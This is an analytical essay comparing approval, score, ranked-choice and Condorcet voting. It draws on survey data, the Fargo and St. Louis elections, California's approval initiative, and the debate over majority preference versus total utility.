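*The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures* (Merrill and Tideman, 1991) uses the American National Election Studies' "feeling thermometer" ratings of politicians from the presidential elections of 1972 to 1984 as voters' utilities. Merrill and Tideman tried several assumptions about which candidates people would approve, and had Condorcet voters rank candidates by these ratings. Approval and Condorcet winners had remarkably similar average utility, while plurality winners had significantly lower average utility when voters were sincere.

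This result agrees with Merrill's earlier simulations. It is based on how real people felt about the candidates, so it doesn't require assuming that opinions follow a bell curve or can be placed on a map. However, the votes are still hypothetical, and we can't tell where a candidate stands politically from how warmly people feel toward them.

Actual approval ballots, by contrast, record what voters did but not how they ranked the candidates, so researchers can't use them to compare candidates one on one, as they did with the ranked ballots from Burlington and Alaska. Regenwetter and Grofman, in *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners*, compare the methods in seven elections. Any such comparison needs a statistical model of how people decide whom to approve, and is only as reliable as that model.

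A survey just before the 2016 presidential election avoided the problem by asking the same people to vote in several ways. Researchers from the Center for Election Science and two French universities conducted it and describe it in the online magazine ProMarket. More than 2,000 respondents voted by plurality, approval and score voting, and by IRV with up to three rankings. They voted once on the four main candidates on the ballot and again on a list of nine, which included Bernie Sanders, who had lost the Democratic nomination to Hillary Clinton, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. The table shows six of the nine.

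| | Plurality | Approval | Average score, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 31.4% | 39.8% | 2.32 |
| Trump | 27.8% | 33.7% | 2.00 |
| Sanders | 20.0% | 39.3% | 2.72 |
| Cruz | 9.7% | 21.5% | 1.93 |
| Johnson | 4.5% | 12.2% | 1.50 |
| Bloomberg | 4.4% | 11.7% | 1.67 |

Clinton won under plurality voting and IRV. Sanders won clearly under score voting and nearly tied with Clinton under approval voting. With only the four main candidates, Clinton led under plurality, approval and score voting.

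Sanders gained the most from approval and score voting, although he stood well to Clinton's left and wasn't the candidate nearest the center. Some conservatives in the sample liked him, perhaps for reasons mostly unrelated to left-right position. Bloomberg, who had a more moderate reputation, scored below Trump. The survey therefore supports the claim that these methods favor candidates with broad appeal, but it also suggests that such candidates aren't always centrists. Sanders also had an advantage because he had been out of the race since the summer and didn't face the attacks that a nominee does.

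Respondents also rated how much they honestly wanted each candidate to win, on a scale from 0 to 5. Approval and score voting matched those ratings better than plurality voting and IRV did. The paper acknowledges that this is hardly surprising for score voting, which used the same scale.

Respondents approved few candidates. The percentages add up to about 1.7 approvals per person from the list of nine and 1.2 from the list of four, far below the French average of 3.15 out of 16.

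### How many second choices would stop a polarizing candidate?

The economist Salvatore Barbaro studies candidates whom one large group ranks first and another ranks last. Barbaro's example divides voters into three groups of 34, 33.5 and 32.5 percent. Each group has its own favorite, and all three rank a fourth candidate second. That candidate would beat every rival one on one but gets no votes under plurality voting. If the candidate then takes a stand that makes the largest group rank them first and everyone else rank them last, they win a plurality election with 34 percent.

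Barbaro compares plurality voting, a Condorcet method and the Borda count across every possible pattern of three polarized groups and three candidates. The Borda count is best at keeping polarizing candidates from winning. More generally, the more points a method gives to second choices, the harder it is for a polarizing candidate to win.

Barbaro's formulas can also show what approval voting would need. Take this electorate, in which nobody ranks C last:

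| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 44% | A, C, B |
| 37% | B, C, A |
| 19% | C, A, B |

C wins if a second choice is worth more than about 0.4 of a first choice. If the same share of each group approves its second choice, approval voting elects C once that share passes about 40 percent.

Nobody can deduce from rankings whether voters would reach that level. In the 2002 French experiment, 88 percent of participants approved more than one candidate, though they had 16 to choose from. *Electoral Methods and Political Polarization* (Barbaro 2024), an earlier version of the paper, found "little support" for optimism about approval voting as a barrier to polarization. The published version cites French and German experiments in which approval voting tended to help moderate or consensus-oriented candidates. The experimental results may look more favorable partly because participants had nothing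 to lose by approving a second choice.

### Fargo

Approval voting elections in Fargo, North Dakota's largest city, had real consequences for voters. They adopted the method in November 2018 by 30,092 votes to 17,282, according to Oxendahl's testimony (2025), and used it in 2020, 2022 and 2024. The figures below come from approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2020), *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) and *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024).

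| Race | Ballots | Approvals per ballot | Leading candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission 2020, two seats | 18,805 | 2.3 | Strand 55.3%, Preston 52.6%, Grindberg 48.9% |
| Mayor 2022 | 15,090 | 1.6 | Mahoney 64.6%, Preston 32.1%, Roers Jones 24.6% |
| Commission 2024, two seats | 14,781 | 2.2 | Turnberg 46.3%, Strand 44.5%, Carlson 38.9% |

The Center for Election Science's *Fargo's second approval voting election runs smoothly* reports an average of 1.37 approvals per ballot in the 2022 mayoral race, but the totals, 23,923 approvals on 15,090 ballots, give an average of 1.59.

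Supporters say that approval voting gave Fargo's winners a bigger mandate. The Associated Press' *Fargo has an election method that helps mainstream candidates* (2025) contrasts the 2018 commission race, whose winners got 18 and 16.5 percent of the vote, with the 2024 race, whose winners had support from 46 and 44.5 percent of voters. This comparison is probably misleading, because each person can normally vote for two candidates in a plurality race for two seats, which makes a candidate's share of the votes much smaller than their share of the voters. The 2024 winners got about 21 and 20 percent of all approvals, only slightly more than the 2018 winners' shares of the vote.

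There is little evidence on where the winners stood politically. Jed Limke, who led the campaign for approval voting, told legislators that it had elected "conservatives and liberals alike" (Limke 2025). The Associated Press reports that the commission's ideological makeup hasn't changed significantly. Ben Koppelman, a Republican state representative, complained that the method elects "vanilla" candidates who avoid hard stances. Koppelman and the supporters roughly agree about what approval voting rewards, but neither side measured the candidates' positions. Three elections in one city are also too few to separate the method's effect from other influences.

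Koppelman's first bill to ban approval voting failed in 2023 because the governor vetoed it. Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* (2025) reports that a new governor signed the second in April 2025. The law bans approval voting and ranked-choice voting in every local, state and federal election in North Dakota and voids any city ordinance that conflicts with it.

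Fargo therefore went back to letting each voter choose only one candidate for mayor in June 2026. State senator Josh Boschee, a Democrat, won the five-way race with nearly 47 percent, according to the local station KFGO. Michelle Turnberg, who had finished first in the 2024 commission race, came second with 27 percent. Because the office and her opponents were different, her drop from first to second can't be attributed to the change in voting method.

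### St. Louis

St. Louis adopted approval voting in 2020 and has used it for city primaries since 2021. According to the campaign group California Approves, the city was still using it in September 2026. The city uses approvals only to choose two finalists, who then meet in an ordinary general election, so the candidate with the most approvals in the primary can lose the general election.

A centrist can need fewer approvals under this design. In the 100-voter center squeeze, if all of Center's supporters approve a second choice, Center needs approval from more than 23 wing voters to win outright, but only more than 13 to finish in the top two and then beat Left in the final. The risk is that the two finalists appeal to the same people. Delemazure and colleagues give an example with 17 voters in which everyone who approves the runner-up also approves the leader. Five voters approve neither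 finalist, and a different rule for choosing the second finalist would have given some or all of them a candidate they approve.

In St. Louis's first approval primary for mayor, in 2021, 57 percent of voters approved of Tishaura Jones and 46 percent approved of Cara Spencer, according to St. Louis Magazine's *Tishaura Jones and Cara Spencer are moving on*. Jones narrowly won the final. The two met again in 2025, and Spencer won.

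| March 2025 primary | Approvals | Share of ballots | Supporters who approved nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara Spencer | 23,826 | 68% | 61% |
| Tishaura Jones | 11,612 | 33% | 58% |
| Michael Butler | 8,701 | 25% | 16% |
| Andrew Jones | 4,769 | 14% | 17% |

In the 2025 St. Louis mayoral race, voters approved 1.4 candidates on average, and 67 percent approved only one (approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025)). In the three-candidate comptroller's race on the same day, the average was 1.2 (approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025)). The St. Louis American reports that fewer than 18 percent of registered voters took part, so these may not be typical voters.

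Spencer had the broadest support. Sixty-seven percent of voters who approved Andrew Jones, a Republican, also approved her, as did 61 percent of those who approved Butler. Tishaura Jones got approvals from 10 and 27 percent of those groups, respectively. Spencer won the final by 32,162 votes to 17,974, according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*.

But approval voting probably made no difference to who came first. About 14,600 people approved only Spencer, more than the total number who approved any rival, so Spencer would still have led if everyone had voted for just one of the candidates they approved. Almost any method would have let such a popular candidate win, so the election doesn't test whether approval voting can help a squeezed centrist win.

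The high rate of single approvals matters more for that question. If only a third of voters approve a second candidate, a middle candidate with few first choices may not get enough support, as in the electorate based on Barbaro's formulas. But many St. Louis voters may have approved only one candidate because they could see that Spencer was far ahead. They also knew that the primary was less decisive because a second vote would follow in April.

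### California's proposal

A much larger test may follow in California, where an initiative from California Approves would let people vote for as many candidates as they like in primaries for state and congressional offices. The two candidates with the most approvals would advance to the general election, as the top two vote-getters do now. In the June 2026 primary for governor, voters could choose only one of 61 candidates, and the two who advanced had 28 and 24.6 percent of the vote.

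For special elections to fill vacancies in Congress or the state legislature, the initiative would abolish the primary and elect whoever gets the most approvals in a single vote. The California Secretary of State lists it as cleared for circulation on November 17, 2026. Supporters have until May 17, 2027 to collect 546,651 signatures and are aiming for the November 2028 ballot.

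## Can a broadly acceptable winner be the wrong winner?

Suppose 100 voters score candidates from 0 to 10. Fifty-three of them give A 10 points and B 8, while the other 47 give B 10 and A 0. B wins by 894 points to 530, even though a majority prefers A. Critics of score voting think this is plainly the wrong result, while supporters think it is the right one because everybody likes B and nearly half the voters can't stand A.

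The majority could have prevented this. If the 53 had given B only 1 point each, A would have won by 530 to 523. At 2 points each, B would still have won, by 576 to 530. A's supporters therefore have to score B almost as low as possible even though they like B, which is risky if they also want to keep out a third candidate they like much less. Approval voting can produce the same upset. If the 53 approve both candidates, B gets 100 approvals and A gets 53.

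The majority can be far larger. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, imagines 98 voters who each rate A one point above B on a scale from 0 to 100, and one voter who gives A 0 and B 100. B wins by two points, although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A.

### Majority preference or total satisfaction?

FairVote's *Comparing single-winner voting methods* states that voting methods "must elect candidates preferred by a majority of voters." Two premises behind this majority standard are that every voter should have equal influence and that nobody can tell whether one person's score of 8 means the same as another's. If both are true, a fair count should record which candidate each voter prefers but not how strongly.

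Darlington also argues on practical grounds that, with two candidates, any method other than majority rule must give some of a candidate's supporters more weight than others, so voters have a reason to exaggerate. In one example, 999 voters form a bell curve and candidate A, at the center, leads B 551 to 448. A also wins under score voting if everyone votes honestly, but nine of B's supporters can change the result by switching to extreme scores. Darlington expects A's supporters to retaliate at the next election. Eventually everyone would use only the top and bottom scores, which would amount to majority rule with more cynical voters.

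Lehtinen (2015) defends the rival standard in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*. Lehtinen's premises are that strength of feeling matters, that the best candidate is therefore the one with the highest total utility, and that researchers can legitimately compare different people's utilities. The same candidate also has the highest average utility, since the number of voters is fixed. If the scores in the first example are true utilities, the majority loses 106 points when B is elected instead of A, and the minority gains 470.

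The two standards agree when everyone has the same amount at stake, because majority rule then maximizes total utility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. When stakes differ, Brighouse and Fleurbaey show that each vote must be weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. Turnout may provide some of this weighting. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) cites a conjecture by Ely that people who care more are more likely to vote, which would bring majority decisions closer to the utilitarian choice. If seven of the 53 stayed home, B would win even a two-way vote, by 47 to 46.

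Comparing utilities is the most disputed step. Kenneth Arrow considered such comparisons meaningless. No choice can reveal how two people's feelings compare, because nobody can choose between living under A with their own tastes and living under B with someone else's. Lehtinen accepts this but argues that researchers can still compare voting methods fairly if they assume the same utilities under each one. Lehtinen also points out that strategic voting hides people's rankings as well as their utilities, so critics who reject utilities as unobservable should have similar doubts about majority preferences.

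This is a good defense of simulations, where the programmer assigns the utilities, but it doesn't show that an 8 means the same on two real ballots. Lehtinen agrees that it would be "preposterously misguided" to assign utilities to millions of voters to find the candidate with the highest total utility in the 2000 US presidential election. In a real election, we can know that B got more points than A, but not that B's victory left people more satisfied overall than A's would have.

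Arrow also objected that a hopeless candidate can change the winner when voters rescale their scores to use the full range. In Arrow's example, two voters give A 1 point, B 0.9 and C 0, while a third gives B 1, A 0.5 and C 0. B wins, but A would win if C dropped out and everyone rescaled. Lehtinen replies that the voters feel the same about A and B in both elections but can express less on the second ballot. If the original scores were true utilities, B is the better choice in both elections.

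### Is a majority requirement a defect?

Warren Smith thinks the majority requirement itself is the mistake. *The "Majority criterion" and Range Voting* gives the example of three people who have to share one pizza. Two prefer pepperoni. The third is Jewish and can't eat it, but all three would be happy with mushroom. Mushroom seems the obvious choice, but a rule that gives the majority its favorite would choose pepperoni.

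Smith also argues more generally that respect for majorities can't be a requirement of good voting, because the best possible method would be to add up honest utilities, and that sometimes overrules a majority. But he assumes that total utility is the right goal, which the critics dispute. I find the pizza example more persuasive, although friends can see why one of them won't eat pepperoni, but voters can't check whether a stranger's 0 is sincere.

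Smith suggests that score voting could protect minorities when a majority would gain a little by hurting them badly, but it could do so only if the majority refrains from using extreme scores. Adding up utilities doesn't always favor the minority either. If a policy gives 90 people 2 points each and takes 10 points from each of the other 10, the total rises by 80. Vulnerable minorities need legal rights whether the standard is majority preference or total utility.

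Another reply, from the Center for Election Science's *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule*, is that a majority can always elect its favorite by voting for nobody else, so it would lose only if it hardly cared who won. That is roughly true of the 53 voters who score the candidates 10 and 8. It is less true of approval voting, where someone who rates A at 100 and B at 55 may approve both.

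This reply is also hard to reconcile with the pizza argument. If majorities do insist, score voting elects the candidate they prefer, and the hoped-for gain in total satisfaction disappears. The original objection still applies when they don't insist, whether because they are generous or because they don't know they are a majority.

When preferences form a cycle, no method can satisfy every majority. The Center for Election Science's *Majority Criterion* gives an example in which, whoever wins, at least 65 percent of voters prefer one particular rival. This refutes the claim that a majority should never be overruled, but not the narrower claim that a candidate should win if more than half the voters rank them first.

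"Preferred by a majority" can mean different things even without a cycle. FairVote credits IRV with a perfect record because, if a majority ranks one group of candidates above all the others, someone from that group wins. But Montroll lost under IRV in Burlington, although a majority preferred him to the winner. The Equal Vote Coalition's *The Relaxed Majority Criterion* proposes a compromise in which a majority should be able to give a second choice some support and still be sure of electing its favorite. STAR's final runoff would do this in the first example, where A would beat B by 53 to 47 without the majority having to hide its support for B.

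Electing the majority's choice may lower total satisfaction only slightly. Merrill, whom Accurate Democracy quotes, concluded that a Condorcet winner "generally has high social utility", though not always the highest. But Merrill's spatial simulations drew voters from bell curves. The loss could be much larger in an electorate split between a bloc that hardly cares and a bloc that cares intensely.

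### Compromise, vague and unknown candidates

Critics also say these methods reward blandness. In a letter to *Science* (2001), Rob Richie, Terry Bouricius and Phillip Macklin argue that approval voting favors the "inoffensive" more than the "centrist". In their example, A is the favorite of 65 voters out of 100, B of 25 and C of 10, but C wins with 75 approvals to A's 70 because many voters find C weak but tolerable. Richie, Bouricius and Macklin expect smart candidates to respond by avoiding controversy and campaigning on slogans such as "I care."

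C could be a politician with clear moderate positions whom most people can accept, or one who has avoided taking positions at all, and the approval totals would be the same. Voters who support a well-known compromise candidate know what that candidate stands for, and calling the candidate bland may only mean that few people are excited.

There is some evidence that approval winners aren't usually lukewarm second choices. Brams and Fishburn examined 16 elections with more than two candidates in scientific and engineering societies. In 12 of them, the winner led both among voters who approved few candidates and among those who approved many. In the other four, the winner did better among voters who approved few. In the Mathematical Association of America's 1987 election, for example, the winner had 28 percent more support than the nearest rival among voters who approved only one candidate.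 Professional society elections are much less partisan than government elections, so this evidence is only mildly reassuring.

Vagueness is a more serious problem, especially for approval voting. Suppose all 100 voters give a vague candidate 6 points out of 10. A rival takes a clear stand, which earns 9 points from 60 voters and 2 from the other 40. The rival wins under score voting, 620 to 600. But under approval voting, if voters approve everyone they would give at least 5 points, the vague candidate wins 100 to 60. Taking a clear stand can lose the approval of voters who disagree, and a candidate gains no approvals by delighting voters who already approve.

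Vagueness hurts a candidate if voters dislike uncertainty. With squared-distance utility, a voter who is unsure where a candidate stands has an expected loss equal to the squared distance to the candidate's average position plus the variance, which measures the uncertainty about that position. A vague candidate at the center therefore loses to a clear one at the same spot, but can beat a clear candidate who is far enough from the center. This assumes that voters notice the uncertainty. If they instead imagine that a vague candidate agrees with them, vagueness helps the candidate.

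An unknown candidate raises a different problem, which depends on how officials treat blank scores. In this example, 100 voters score candidates from 0 to 10.

| Candidate | Voters who give a score | Average of those scores | Total, counting blanks as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| Less well known | 60 | 8 | 480 |
| Unknown | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If the highest average wins, an unknown candidate can win on the scores of two friends. If blanks count as 0 and the highest total wins, the well-known candidate beats the less well-known one, who is penalized for being unfamiliar. *Why the "quorum rule"* recommends electing the candidate with the highest average among those whose total is at least half the highest total. That minimum is 300 points here, so the unknown candidate is ineligible and the less well-known one wins.

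The current rule closes two loopholes in earlier versions, according to *Why the 'half' cutoff in rule d?*. One version disqualified any candidate whom more than half the voters left blank. If A and B had 26 percent support each and C had 48 percent, the supporters of A and B could knock C out by agreeing to leave C blank. A later version required a candidate to have only about a quarter as many scores as the most-scored candidate. Then 26 percent of voters could elect a write-in candidate by giving them the top score, if nobody else thought to give them a 0.

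*Blanks (Xs)* argues that voters provide much of the protection against an obscure candidate winning on a few high scores, because they often give zeros instead of leaving blanks. In an exit poll with seven candidates, voters gave an average of nearly three zeros per ballot, and over 70 percent more zeros than blanks. If 5 percent of voters gave an obscure candidate the top score of 99, half the rest gave a 0, and the others left the candidate blank, the candidate would average only about 9.

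The page also defends averaging as an unbiased estimate of what everyone would think of a candidate, like estimating the total of 5,000 dice when only 1,000 are visible. This works only if the voters who score the candidate are a random sample of all voters. People who have heard of a minor candidate are often supporters, as Laslier found in France, so their average is probably too high. Approval voting avoids this problem because it treats a blank as a refusal to approve. An unknown candidate therefore can't win on a few votes, but a good newcomer is at a disadvantage.

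### Does the center deserve to win?

In a single-winner election, a centrist spares both wings the result they fear most. That is a strong reason to elect the centrist when voters on each side can live with the compromise. The argument is weaker when both camps find the compromise nearly as bad as losing, because the centrist can then have the lowest total score, as in the earlier two-camp example. The centrist would still beat either rival one on one if neither camp has a majority without the few voters in the middle. Majority preference would then favor the centrist and total satisfaction would not, the reverse of the usual dispute.

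A method that rewards broad support can also shut out people with an unusual complaint. In 1986, Irwin Feerst, who claimed to represent "working engineers", ran for president-elect of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers against the board's two nominees. He got 35 percent of the vote and came within 242 votes of winning. The board adopted approval voting the next year, partly in response. Feerst called it a deliberate move against his candidacy, and in 1988 he finished last of four candidates. His supporters could reasonably object that the establishment had changed the rules after nearly losing, though the board could answer just as reasonably that its two nominees had split a majority.

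The center of opinion can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to questions with a correct answer. If three people each independently have a 60 percent chance of being right, their majority is right about 65 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority is right about 35 percent of the time, and larger groups do even worse. An electorate that misunderstands a problem may therefore reject a change it needs. Adding up voters' scores doesn't fix this if the scores come from the same mistaken beliefs. But a method that favors candidates far from the center can't select the ones who are right.

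Some of these complaints apply to any method of electing a single person. Whoever becomes mayor, large groups of voters will have preferred someone else. Brams argues that approval voting suits single offices, where a good society should be "majoritarian in its choice of leaders", but not a council meant to reflect a variety of views. If 60 percent of voters approve all five candidates of one party for a five-seat council and the other 40 percent approve all five of another, the larger party wins every seat.

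A proportional method would give the smaller party two of the five seats. FairVote recommends a proportional version of ranked-choice voting for this purpose and notes that proportional versions of approval and score voting have had little use. Proportional seats give a minority a voice, but a party with 49 percent of the seats can still lose every vote.
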